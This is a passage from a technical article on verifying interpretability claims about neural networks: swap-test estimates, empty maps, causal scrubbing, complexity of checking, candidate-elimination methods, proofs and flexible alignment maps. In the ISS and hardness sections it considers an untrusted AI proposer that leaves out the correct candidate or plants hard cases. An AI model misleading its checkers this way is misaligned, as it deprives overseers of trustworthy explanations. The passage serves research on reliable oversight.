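In Asiaee's experiments, a sampler that learned from past failures needed more tests than plain random sampling. It took a median of 118 runs, against 88, to show that a poor abstraction had an IIA below 70%. Certifying a borderline map took it 3,800 runs, against 1,217. There were only five trials of each, and the results varied widely. The poor abstraction also failed on nearly half of all swaps, so random sampling found failures easily. A fairer trial would use a map that fails rarely and in a recognisable place. A directed search can still find a counterexample to a claim of exact abstraction.

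### The choice of swaps changes the claim

The MNIST scores in the table come from mild interventions, in which each kept unit has a 10% chance of being swapped, or about 26 swaps at a time when 256 units are kept. When Asiaee raised the chance to 50%, the estimate for the 256 most variable units fell from 99% to 69%. At 50%, merged units scored 56% and random units 52%. Only the trivial abstraction, which keeps the whole network, reached 90%.

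Neither setting gives the "real" IIA, so the checker should ideally choose both a harsh and a mild distribution before testing. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions. He also says that CIF solves an estimation problem, not an identification problem. It estimates how often two models agree on a stated family of swaps, but doesn't establish whether the abstraction has captured the right causal structure.

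The results for the random units support that warning. An arbitrary half of a layer is not an explanation, yet it received a valid certificate for 90% in 249 runs. A certified score therefore means little unless the checker knows what a bad map would score on the same tests.

### The map that changes nothing

The easiest bad map to analyse is an empty one, which assigns a variable to neurons that don't affect the output. On random pairs from the three-object equality task, an empty map scores about 56%, because the network's output matches the high-level model's whenever a swap should leave the output unchanged.

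The empty map's score depends on the mix of pairs. If the base and source differ on the first equality in half of the pairs, the empty map scores 50%. If they differ in only 5% of the pairs, it scores 95% and would pass a statistically valid test for "at least 90%" after a few hundred swaps.

The checker can work out this baseline from the high-level model alone, by counting the tests on which the swap changes the prediction. The checker can usefully report a score as the share of the distance from the baseline to 100% that the map covers. An IIA of 97% covers 94% of that distance when the baseline is 50%, but only 40% when the baseline is 95%. In the second case, only about 37 of 738 tests can show whether the swap works.

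The empty map and the sloppy map fail on different pairs. Testing only "impactful" pairs, on which the prediction changes, exposes the empty map. But it makes the test easier to pass for the sloppy map, which assigns the whole hidden layer to the first equality and so always produces the source's answer.

| First equality, base and source | Second equality, base and source | Correct effect of swapping the first equality | Empty map | Whole-layer map |
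|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | none | right | right |
| different | same | answer reverses | wrong | right |
| same | different | none | right | wrong |
| different | different | answer reverses | wrong | wrong |

With equal numbers of each kind of pair, both bad maps score 50% and a correct map scores 100%. The third kind of pair is the most useful for catching maps that move too much information, but a checker who keeps only pairs with a changed prediction discards it.

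The checker can also require a good score on each of the four kinds of pair separately. If the 5% chance of error is split evenly among them, a margin of 0.05 takes 1,016 tests of each kind, or 4,064 in total. This is over five times as many tests as one overall score needs, but it prevents easy successes on one kind of pair from offsetting failures on another.

When comparing two maps, or a map with a baseline, the checker should run both on the same swaps, because the difference then usually varies less than either score. In one such comparison on MNIST, Asiaee found a difference of 3.3 percentage points between merged and random units. The betting interval of plus or minus 1.6 points excluded a difference of zero, but the Hoeffding interval of plus or minus 6.7 points did not.

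### Where the disagreements fall

The four kinds of pair come from the high-level model, so they expose only failures that depend on its variables. A map may also fail on inputs that differ in a way the high-level model leaves out. The bucketing method that Li and colleagues published in May 2026 searches for such inputs without requiring a description of what they have in common.

The method starts with inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the map. It then swaps every input with every other and links two inputs if the swap works in both directions. Next it looks for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finding the largest such group exactly is intractable in general, so Li and colleagues grow groups greedily from the ten inputs with the most links. Finally, they train a classifier to predict whether a new input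 belongs to the well-explained group.

Their first example is a version of GPT-2 that they trained to evaluate a logical formula, which is true if two comparisons both hold or if a third one does. They deliberately tried to place the final answer too early in the network and got an IIA of about 78%, which looks like a decent but noisy map. When they bucketed the inputs, they found that the map worked on those where the first two comparisons did not both hold. On those inputs the answer depends only on the third comparison, and the location held the result of that comparison rather than the final answer.

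A short calculation supports this reading. Each comparison is true half the time. If the location holds only the third comparison, a swap goes wrong when the source's third comparison is false and the base and source differ on whether the first two both hold. This has probability 1/2 × 3/8, or about 19%, which would give an IIA of 81%. So one missing variable accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. Li and colleagues recovered the remaining steps of the formula by repeating the procedure.

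The second example uses Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question about one of them. In the proposed high-level model, the network finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable under this map, and nearly all the success came from questions about the first three statements or the last one. When Li and colleagues restricted the claim to those positions, the IIA was 90% on new inputs, so the position rule describes the network well only near the ends of the list. Using a classifier based on the network's internal features to pick the inputs raised the IIA to 98%.

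In Li and colleagues' third example, a map for the language people speak in a given city had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out swaps in Llama-3.1-8B. Its IIA was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones, but they read the result as a failure of the map because it breaks down when a swap crosses from one language to another. A checker who saw only the 98% could easily take the map for a success, even though a swap between two cities with the same language should leave the answer unchanged, so the empty map would do just as well.

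Anyone who accepts a map for one region of the input space needs to know the baseline inside that region and how much of the input space the region covers. The checker must also fix the region's boundary and then draw new tests inside it, since a region chosen because the swaps worked there will score well on those same swaps.

Bucketing takes a lot of compute compared with estimating a single score. For the Gemma example, Li and colleagues compared 512 prompts with one another, which took 261,632 swaps. They note that bucketing must start from a task and a candidate map, and that they tried it mostly on hypotheses with one variable. With several interacting variables, small errors may add up until no large well-explained group remains.

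### Scrambling what the map calls irrelevant

An ordinary swap leaves the parts of the network that the map omits as they were in the base run. Suppose a map for the equality task assigns the second equality to inert neurons and omits the neurons that actually carry it. Every swap of the first equality will still succeed, because the omitted neurons keep the base run's value for the second. Swaps of the second equality would reveal the error, and a checker can also test the omitted parts directly.

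*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a method for checking a map on a sample of tests. The method makes every replacement of activations that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. A part that represents a variable may take its activation from any input on which that variable has the same value, and a part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis may take its activation from any input.

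For the base (A,A,B,B), the neurons for the first equality could take their values from (C,C,A,B), whose first pair also matches, and those for the second from (A,C,C,C), whose second pair also matches. The ignored neurons could take theirs from (B,A,C,A), whose second pair differs. If the hypothesis is right, the output should still be true. But if the ignored neurons really carry the second equality, the output becomes false because they now encode a mismatch in the second pair.

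The full algorithm works back recursively from the output, making as many replacements as the hypothesis allows in a single run. It then compares the scrubbed network's performance with the original's. Unlike a swap test, it doesn't use the high-level model to predict a changed output. The two methods complement each other because swap tests check that the right changes have an effect, while scrubbing checks that supposedly harmless changes have none.

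Redwood Research tried this check on a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The team scaled performance so that the original network scored 100% and shuffled labels scored 0%. Under two partial versions of the team's explanation, the network kept 88% and 84% of its performance. Under the complete explanation, which made more specific claims and so permitted more replacements (up to 51 different inputs in one run), it kept 72%. The team also tested the usual account of how a two-layer language model continues repeated sequences, and the model kept only 35%. After the researchers added several more information paths to the account, the model kept 86%.

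Such numbers are hard to turn into an acceptance criterion. One author later admitted to being "pretty confused" about what they mean, and couldn't say whether a low score indicates a mostly correct explanation with some details missing or a basically wrong one. The method also follows every path through the graph separately, so in the worst case the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

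A high score can also mislead. Redwood Research warns that scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, so it may accept a detector for one as a detector for the other. Scrubbing can also pass an explanation that leaves out an important mechanism. For example, a network may have a useful rule of thumb and a second mechanism that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the second mechanism only lowers performance, so an explanation that ignores it can seem to account for all of the network's performance.

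A proposer can also exploit the choice of how to write down the network. Before saying which parts matter, researchers using causal scrubbing may rewrite the network's computation in any form that gives the same outputs, for instance by splitting one component into several. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this freedom one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the same work. They suggest letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever that changes the scrubbed result most. If an explanation omits a mechanism that matters, the adversary can put it back and show that the score changes.

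## What it costs to check every possible test

A claim of exact abstraction covers every base, every source and every choice of variables to swap, so a random sample can't prove it. A computer running a million swaps a second would take about 317 years to run the 10^16 swaps needed to check the first equality in the 100-object task. Each extra bit of input doubles the number of inputs and quadruples the number of base-source pairs. Exhaustive testing is therefore feasible only for toy networks, and a checker who wants certainty about a larger network needs a shortcut.

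### NP, coNP and one level up

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Theorists call a problem tractable if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, which they call polynomial time.

A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. One example is whether a given logic circuit can ever output true. The proof is an input that makes it output true, which anyone can check by running the circuit. Nobody knows a method that finds such inputs quickly for every circuit. This question is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every question in NP.

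A question is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is whether a circuit outputs false on every input. A single input that makes the circuit output true proves the answer is "no", but a "yes" has no obvious short proof.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions of the form "is there a ... such that for every ...". For example, a hospital might ask whether there is a staff rota that covers every shift no matter which tenth of the staff falls ill. Writing down a good rota doesn't prove that it is good, because somebody still has to check it against every possible set of absences.

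Most theorists believe that these classes really differ, but nobody has proved it.

### Where checking and finding fall

The following derivation applies these standard definitions to swap tests and is not a published theorem. Suppose the network, the high-level model and the alignment map all have descriptions of manageable length and run quickly, and every number has a fixed number of bits. The proposer claims that the network and the high-level model agree on every swap. If the claim is false, some two inputs and a list of variables form a counterexample. The checker can confirm it with one swap, so checking the claim is in coNP.

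Checking a map is also as hard as any problem in coNP. A neural network can compute any logic circuit C, because with inputs of 0 and 1 a neuron can compute "a and b" as max(0, a + b − 1) and "not a" as 1 − a, and these two operations are enough to build any circuit. If the submitted high-level model always outputs false, the map is correct exactly when C never outputs true. Deciding whether a circuit never outputs true is coNP-complete, so a fast way to check every map would also solve that problem quickly for every circuit.

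Nobody would submit such an empty model, but the argument also works for the model with two equalities. Suppose each object is a string of bits and a network solves the equality task correctly. We can add neurons that compute C from the bits of the four objects and reverse the network's answer whenever C outputs true. If C never outputs true, the extra neurons have no effect and the usual map is exact. If C outputs true on any input, the network gets that input wrong and the map is false. To judge the map, the checker therefore has to find out whether C can ever output true.

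Finding a map means determining whether there is a high-level model and an alignment map, within some length limit, that pass every test. This question is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy because it puts "is there" in front of "for every". Without the length limit, the proposer could submit the whole network as its own high-level model, which would pass every test without explaining anything.

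| Question | On a fixed list of tests | On every possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Does this map pass? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a short map that passes? | in NP | in the second level |

In both columns, checking is one level below finding. With a perfect checker, finding a map that passes all tests would be only an NP problem, because the proposer could guess a map and have the checker test it. But the entries for finding are upper bounds, and the derivation doesn't prove that finding is harder. If the rules allow only one candidate map, finding and checking are the same problem. Although checking is lower in the hierarchy, no known method does it quickly in every case.

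The table concerns exact claims. A single counterexample doesn't refute the weaker claim that the IIA is at least 95% over all possible swaps. Deciding that claim exactly requires counting the failures, which theorists think is even harder. In practice, though, the weaker claim is much easier to check, because a random sample can estimate the IIA to within a margin.

### Published results on related questions

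Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, studied whether a high-level model that only approximately matches a detailed one can be made to match it exactly by rewriting the rules of one of the models while keeping its variables. They prove in Theorem 5.5 that a procedure allowed to guess can decide this in time polynomial in the number of interventions multiplied by the number of input settings. To repair the high-level model, the procedure guesses how the inputs of the two models correspond and in what order the high-level variables affect one another, then checks the guess against every case.

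This result belongs in the bottom left of the table because it concerns finding something that fits an explicit list of cases. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the question is hard. The bound can also be enormous in practice, since the list for the 100-object task has 10^8 input settings, not counting interventions.

Some maps can't be repaired this way. Beckers and colleagues describe a chain in which X1 affects X2 and X2 affects X3. If a map puts X1 and X3 into one high-level variable and X2 into another, each high-level variable has to affect the other, so no high-level model without loops can match the chain, whatever its rules. An alignment map that groups neurons from an early layer with neurons from a late one could have the same problem.

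Most of the other complexity results concern circuits in the interpretability sense, which are subnetworks rather than logic circuits. A circuit claim is simpler than a causal abstraction map because it has no named variables. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks). They found that many versions are intractable, often even for approximate answers, but that some less ambitious ones are tractable.

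How hard it is to check a circuit depends on what the proposer claims about it. A claim that the circuit gives the network's answer on one particular input can be checked with a single run, while finding a small circuit with this property requires a search over subsets of the network. If the claim covers all inputs, checking is in coNP and finding is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as for maps. A claim that no smaller circuit would work is harder to check, because confirming it requires showing that every smaller circuit fails on some input, which is itself a second-level question. A checker who only wants to know whether an explanation is correct shouldn't also demand proof that it is the shortest one.

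A "quasi-minimal" circuit can substitute for the smallest circuit and takes less computation to find. Adolfi and colleagues use the term for a circuit that works and contains at least one part whose removal would break it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) explain in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that a binary search can find one. The search puts the parts in order and removes the first half, then removes more if the circuit still works and fewer if it doesn't. In a network with 72 parts, this takes at most seven checks. Trying to remove each part once takes 72 checks, and repeating such passes until no single part can be removed takes up to 2,628.

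Even that last procedure may leave useless parts behind. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, the correct output is x2, and a circuit combines one component that holds x2 with two that each hold x1. The two copies of x1 cancel when combined. Removing any single component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x1 leaves it correct.

### What worst-case hardness does not show

A hardness proof shows that no method is fast on every network, assuming that the relevant complexity classes differ. It relies on networks built to encode difficult logic problems. A network that learned arithmetic by gradient descent may have regularities that make it much easier to check, and these proofs don't show how often that happens. SAT solvers regularly solve very large practical instances of the satisfiability problem, even though it is NP-complete.

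Approximation doesn't remove worst-case hardness either. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, report that understanding cognitive systems through their implementation stays hard even with many practical obstacles removed, and is also hard to approximate. This doesn't rule out estimating IIA from random swaps, because that estimate concerns only an average.

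Evidence that most trained networks are easy to check would help a checker whose proposer makes honest mistakes. It would be less useful if the proposer had also helped train the network, because the proposer could then have built in a hard case like the added circuit C.

### Testing only where the candidates disagree

A checker can skip most tests if the set of possible explanations is limited. Suppose some location in the equality network stores either the first equality or just the identity of the first object. Let the base be (A,A,B,B) and the source (C,C,B,B). If the location stores the equality, swapping in the source's value changes nothing and the output stays true. If it stores the first object, the network now compares C with A and outputs false because they differ. Either result eliminates one candidate. With (C,A,B,B) as the source, both candidates predict false, so the test can't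 distinguish them.

Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* introduced in September 2026, turns this into a procedure.

1. Collect all the candidate models that fit the ordinary data.
2. Find an intervention on which two of them disagree, by default the cheapest one. The cost measures how far an intervention departs from the original input.
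3. Run it on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Stop when no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

If the true model was among the candidates, it is still among them at the end. The remaining candidates all agree on every permitted intervention, so they all agree with the true model. This is certain, even for interventions that nobody ran. The checker can verify the stopping condition from the candidates alone.

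Finding the next test can be hard, because deciding whether any intervention within a cost limit separates two models is NP-complete, even when every variable is true or false and depends on at most two others. In one of the proofs, as in the derivation above, one model computes a logical formula and the other always outputs false, so a separating test is an input that makes the formula true. The problem becomes tractable if each intervention may change only a fixed number of variables, because the checker can then list every allowed intervention.

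The main experiment used networks that read three handwritten digits. The first digit, the pointer, selects the left of the other two if it is below five and the right otherwise. The correct answer is whether the selected digit is five or more. In the ordinary images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could use either shape or colour. Each candidate assigns the network an internal reading for every digit at every colour, and there are infinitely many candidates. The researchers searched all of them for disagreements with an exact optimisation method.

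With colour changes kept within a fairly small limit, ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, out of about 212 allowed, before the candidates agreed to within 0.05 in output probability. Choosing tests at random and stopping by the same rule required about eight times as much total colour change. The researchers also ran every permitted intervention to check the certificates. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates. On the 4% of images where the true model was not among them, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

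The method can fail badly when all the candidates are wrong in the same way, as it did on three further networks. In every candidate, one internal unit, the reading of the pointer digit, determined which digit the network read. In the networks themselves, a separate part determined this, so changing the unit had no effect. ISS never tested for this error because the candidates' predictions about the unit were all the same. When interventions on the unit and a larger total change were allowed, 97% of the runs ended with an invalid certificate.

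The remedy is to run some random tests even after the candidates agree. Twenty random tests refuted 69% of the invalid certificates. If all the invalid certificates had failed equally often, each would have been wrong on about 6% of tests, and roughly 50 tests would have caught 95% of the invalid certificates.

ISS therefore needs a set of candidates that the checker has reason to trust. If an untrusted AI supplies the set, it can leave out the correct one. The digit networks also had one known unit for each digit's reading, whereas an ordinary network would first need a learned alignment, for example from DAS.

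### Proofs that come with the map

The proposer can also submit a certificate, such as a proof that the map is right on every test, so that the checker only has to check the proof. The handcrafted equality network has a short proof. Its score was |d1 − d2| − (1 − ε)·d1 − (1 − ε)·d2, where d1 and d2 are the distances within the two pairs, and a positive score means false. Swapping the first equality takes d1 from the source and keeps d2 from the base, so the formula still applies and the proof has only three cases.

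- If both distances are zero, the score is 0 and the output is true, as it should be.
- If one distance is zero and the other is d, the score is ε·d. This is positive, so the output is correctly false.
- If neither is zero, call the larger one a and the smaller one b. The score is ε·a − (2 − ε)·b, which must not be positive.

The map is therefore exact if the largest distance between two different objects is at most (2 − ε)/ε times the smallest. Suppose 100 objects are evenly spaced on a line, so the distances run from 1 to 99. With ε = 0.02, the permitted ratio is exactly 99, and the map is right on all 10^16 pairs. With ε = 0.021, the permitted ratio falls to about 94, and the map fails on roughly one pair in 8,400. A sample of 738 random swaps would miss that error about nine times in ten. Checking the proof requires confirming that the weights give this formula, following a few lines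 of algebra and comparing 4,950 distances.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this approach on small trained transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest. The aim was to prove that a network's accuracy was at least some value. The obvious proof is to run every input, which takes about 16.8 million runs for four numbers between 0 and 63. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works, for instance that it attends more to larger numbers.

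"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 computer-assisted proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on accuracy. This suggests that a short proof with a tight bound is evidence of a real explanation. However, these proofs concern accuracy and don't establish a causal abstraction.

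The main obstacle was noise in the weights. In the handcrafted network, connections that should have no effect have a weight of exactly zero, but in a trained network they usually have small values with no apparent pattern. Suppose 1,000 such connections can each move a score by up to 0.001. Their effects mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of around 0.03, but without information about the pattern, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. If the network separates true from false by a margin of 0.1, the proof fails even though the network works. These allowances also grow from one layer to the next.

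### Letting a verifier do the search

A general-purpose program can sometimes produce the guarantee without any insight into the network. A neural network verifier takes a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the region. It may instead find a violation or run out of time. In February 2026, Hadad and colleagues used one to find circuits with guarantees. They joined the full network and the candidate circuit into one larger network and had the verifier check whether the two outputs could ever differ by more than a set tolerance.

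They started with the whole network and removed one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the guarantee still held. For comparison, they ran the same procedure but tested each removal only on sample images. The parts were single neurons in the digit network and filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) in the others.

| Images | Parts in the network | Time with samples | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time with proofs |
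|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport runways | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 180 s |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 2,971 s |

All the circuits from the slower method held throughout the region, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits. Most of the sampled circuits failed on some input very close to the images they had passed on.

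The search took between 3 and 50 minutes and made one check for each part of the network, so a single check took roughly 20 to 40 seconds on average. A checker who received a finished circuit would need only one such check.

A second experiment came closer to swap tests. The circuit ran on one image while the rest of the network took its activations from another, which is an interchange intervention on everything outside the circuit. The verifier's guarantee had to cover every possible source image in a continuous region, and verification took between 176 and 5,409 seconds. In principle, a checker could join a network to a high-level model in the same way and have the verifier look for a swap on which their outputs differ.

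Each guarantee covers only small regions around three chosen images, far short of all inputs. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, on which researchers routinely run swap tests, has over 700,000 times as many. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Within these limits, the verifier ran out of time on only 1 to 5% of the sampled circuits, even though this kind of verification is NP-hard in the worst case.

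### Does every true map have a short proof?

Some exact maps probably have no short certificate that a checker could verify quickly, even though they are right on every test. If every exact map had one, every problem in coNP would also be in NP, and most theorists doubt that.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a weaker requirement, which its researcher Eric Neyman set out in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025). The intuition is that when a circuit has a property that would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit, there should be a reason for it that somebody can write down briefly.

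The formal version concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits without losing information. The property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 2^n chance of producing such an output, so about 2^n of them should. For n = 10, that is about 1,024 inputs, and the chance that none does is around 10^−445.

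The conjecture is that there is a fast verification procedure that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, accepts every circuit with the property when given the right advice for that circuit, and rejects at least 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The procedure may wrongly accept some circuits that lack the property, so the advice needn't be a proof, and the conjecture doesn't require coNP questions to have short proofs in general.

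Nobody has proved the conjecture or found such a procedure. If the conjecture is true, it would give some reason to hope that networks with striking regularities have explanations that a checker can verify, even where a full proof would be too long. But even if the advice exists, finding it could be very hard. The 99% figure applies to circuits drawn at random, and a proposer who could choose the circuit might pick one of the exceptions. Such a procedure would therefore not be a sound criterion against an adversary by itself.

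## Which kinds of map to admit

A proposer with enough freedom in choosing the change of coordinates can build a map that passes every swap test for almost any high-level model. A proof that the map passes then means little. The checker therefore has to decide which kinds of map to admit before testing any of them, though every restriction risks excluding some true maps.

### When the map makes the comparison

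*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit for the equality task that never stores the second equality. The circuit computes the first equality, but it computes and outputs the final answer directly from all four inputs. The usual high-level model looks like a wrong description of this circuit.

A small reversible change of coordinates makes it fit. The map keeps the first equality and replaces the answer with a coordinate that is true when the first equality and the answer have the same truth value. On ordinary runs this coordinate always equals the second equality, so the map assigns it to Y2.

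| State | First equality (Y1) | New coordinate (Y2) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A,A,B,B) | true | true | true |
| Source (A,B,B,C) | false | false | true |
| Base, with Y1 taken from the source | false | true | false |

In the last row, the swap determines the first two entries, and the map computes the answer when it translates the state back. The new coordinate is true, so the answer must match the first equality, which is now false. The high-level model also predicts false. Its prediction matches the map's answer on every swap, so the abstraction is exact, but the map compares the two equalities and the circuit only passes on the result.

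### The theorem and its five assumptions

Sutter and colleagues proved that something similar is possible for nearly any network. If a network solves a task, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, and under five assumptions, each layer has a reversible map that makes every swap succeed.

1. **The possible inputs are countable.** This is true of text and digital images, but not of networks that accept arbitrary real numbers.
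2. **No layer loses information about the input.** Different inputs must always produce different internal states. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random initial weights, if activations are exact real numbers. They also found no collisions in their small equality networks. Narrow layers and some activation functions can violate it.
3. **Every output is reachable from every layer.** For each possible answer, some internal state must make that answer the clear winner. Language models with large vocabularies can violate this in theory, but seem to satisfy it in practice.
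4. **The algorithm fits into the network.** Each variable needs its own neuron, in an order that matches the algorithm, with at least one neuron left over in every layer. This is easy to satisfy with a large network and a small high-level model.
5. **The network solves the task on every input.** Few trained networks are perfect, but people mostly want to explain networks that perform well.

The second assumption matters a great deal. In the handcrafted equality network, the first hidden layer keeps only the differences within each pair, so (A,A,B,B) and (C,C,B,B) produce the same state. A high-level model that stores the first object's identity predicts that swapping this value between the two inputs changes the output. But the network's two internal states are identical, so the swap can't change the output under any map. When a network discards information, a wrong high-level model can therefore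 fail the check even if the checker admits every reversible map.

When the network keeps all the information in its input, Sutter and colleagues construct the map by taking the internal states that ordinary runs produce and choosing new coordinates for them so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. The coordinate for Y1 then encodes all four objects instead of just the first equality.

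After a swap, one coordinate holds the source's code and the others hold the base's. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any unused internal state. Sutter and colleagues pick a state from which the network gives the answer the high-level model predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists, and because the network is continuous, infinitely many nearby states give the same answer. The map can therefore stay reversible by using a different state for each mixture.

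For the three-object equality task, suppose a layer has one coordinate for Y1, one for Y2 and one left over. Each can hold the code of any of the 81 inputs, which gives 81^3 = 531,441 combinations. Only 81 of them occur in ordinary runs. The map sets the result for the other 531,360, which requires only that the network have some states that lead to "true" and others that lead to "false". Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting.

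### What flexible maps achieve in practice

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but gradient descent might not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map on an equality network with three layers of 16 neurons. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search finds the best ones to assign to each variable. The linear map is the kind that DAS learns. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network with ten layers. Each layer adds a learned function of some coordinates to the others, so subtracting that function reverses the layer.

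The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the IIA for the model with both equalities fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. A researcher would normally conclude that the two equalities are easier to find in the earlier layers. With the reversible networks, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer supported that conclusion.

The most flexible map also reached an IIA of over 80% on an equality network with random weights, in the best of five runs. An untrained network has learned no procedure for the task, so the map must have supplied much of the computation.

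The high-level model that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, because further experiments suggested that the internal states do contain the object's identity. The identity is probably harder to map than an equality because the first object is a list of four real numbers, whereas an equality is a single bit.

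Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, the kind of name completion that Asiaee studied in GPT-2, and only the two largest models had learned it. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

An eight-layer reversible map reached an IIA of nearly 100% on untrained models of every size. The trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the internal states of these small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract.

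They also followed the 410M model through training. The eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, even though the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly tracked the model's accuracy.

Untrained models violate the fifth assumption, and a checker can catch this. When base and source are the same input, a swap leaves the network's ordinary answer unchanged, so the abstraction is false if that answer is usually wrong. An IIA well above the network's ordinary accuracy therefore suggests that the map is adding something, and Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw this even with linear maps. Comparing the two accuracies takes almost no extra compute, but it can't detect a false map for a network that solves the task.

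### Does the theorem make causal abstraction useless?

Sutter and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map works on new inputs. When they trained and tested maps on different names in an indirect object identification task, the IIA on the test names was low. The learned maps did work on new examples when the same names appeared in both sets, so a checker who draws fresh tests from the training distribution may miss the failure on new names.

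Geiger and colleagues also doubt that the required maps are easy to learn, writing that even multi-layer reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true of the model that stores the first object, but reversible networks fitted the model with both equalities almost perfectly.

Their main reply is that a network can implement an algorithm without being well explained by it, and they are willing to say that a network matched to an algorithm by an unrestricted map implements it, even though the algorithm may explain the network's behaviour poorly. If the goal is to control one network on one fixed task, they see little wrong with such a map, because it still shows how to change the network's state to get a predicted output.

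People usually want an explanation to cover inputs nobody has tested, or the network's behaviour after further training. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who solves the equality task with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. If she judges each pair and then compares the judgments, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. A map fitted only to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that these variables helped predict success on variants of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

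This seems the right standard for most uses of an accepted map. Unrestricted maps are acceptable when someone only wants to steer the network on the inputs tested. Anyone who wants to predict the network's behaviour on other inputs needs evidence that the network, not the map, carries out the algorithm.

### Admitting only linear maps

The simplest restriction is to admit only linear maps, including rotations. No linear map can make the two-equality model fit the circuit that skips the second equality. After a swap in linear coordinates, every number in the internal state is the sum of a part from the source and a part from the base. The circuit reads its answer from one such number, with a high value meaning true and a low value meaning false. Write s for the source's part and b for the base's, with subscripts for the truth value of the equality that each should supply. The high-level model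 requires:

- s_true + b_true and s_false + b_false are both high
- s_true + b_false and s_false + b_true are both low

The two high values and the two low values add up to the same total, so these requirements contradict each other. A linear map can pass only if later layers of the network compare the equalities. This may also be why linear maps did worse in the third layer of the trained network, where little computation remains.

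If the checker admits only rotations, it rejects true maps when the network stores a variable non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found this kind of storage in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences. The direction of a vector identifies a symbol, and its size gives the symbol's position. Symbols at different positions share the same directions at different sizes, so a rotation can't separate them by position. A rotation can isolate a circle of months, because the circle lies in a plane.

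Nobody knows how many true maps a linear-only rule would reject. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. This is some reassurance, but researchers mostly search with linear tools, which would miss such variables. Sutter and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask what a method can reveal about an assumption built into it.

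Linear maps can also be very flexible in large networks. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer has 120 free parameters, while a rotation of a Llama-3.1-8B layer, which is 4,096 numbers wide, has about 8.4 million. Some false maps are linear, so admitting only linear maps isn't enough by itself.

### Limiting the length of the map

A checker could instead admit non-linear maps but limit the number of bits needed to write one down. This would exclude a table with half a million separate entries. But the entries follow a pattern, so a short program might produce them. The program would decode the source and base inputs from the internal state, run the high-level model on them, and choose an internal state that leads to the predicted answer.

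The map for the circuit without a second equality is even shorter because it contains only one comparison. To exclude it, the length limit would have to be below the length of a single rule of the high-level model. Few true non-linear encodings are likely to be that simple, so a limit strict enough to be safe would probably reject most of them.

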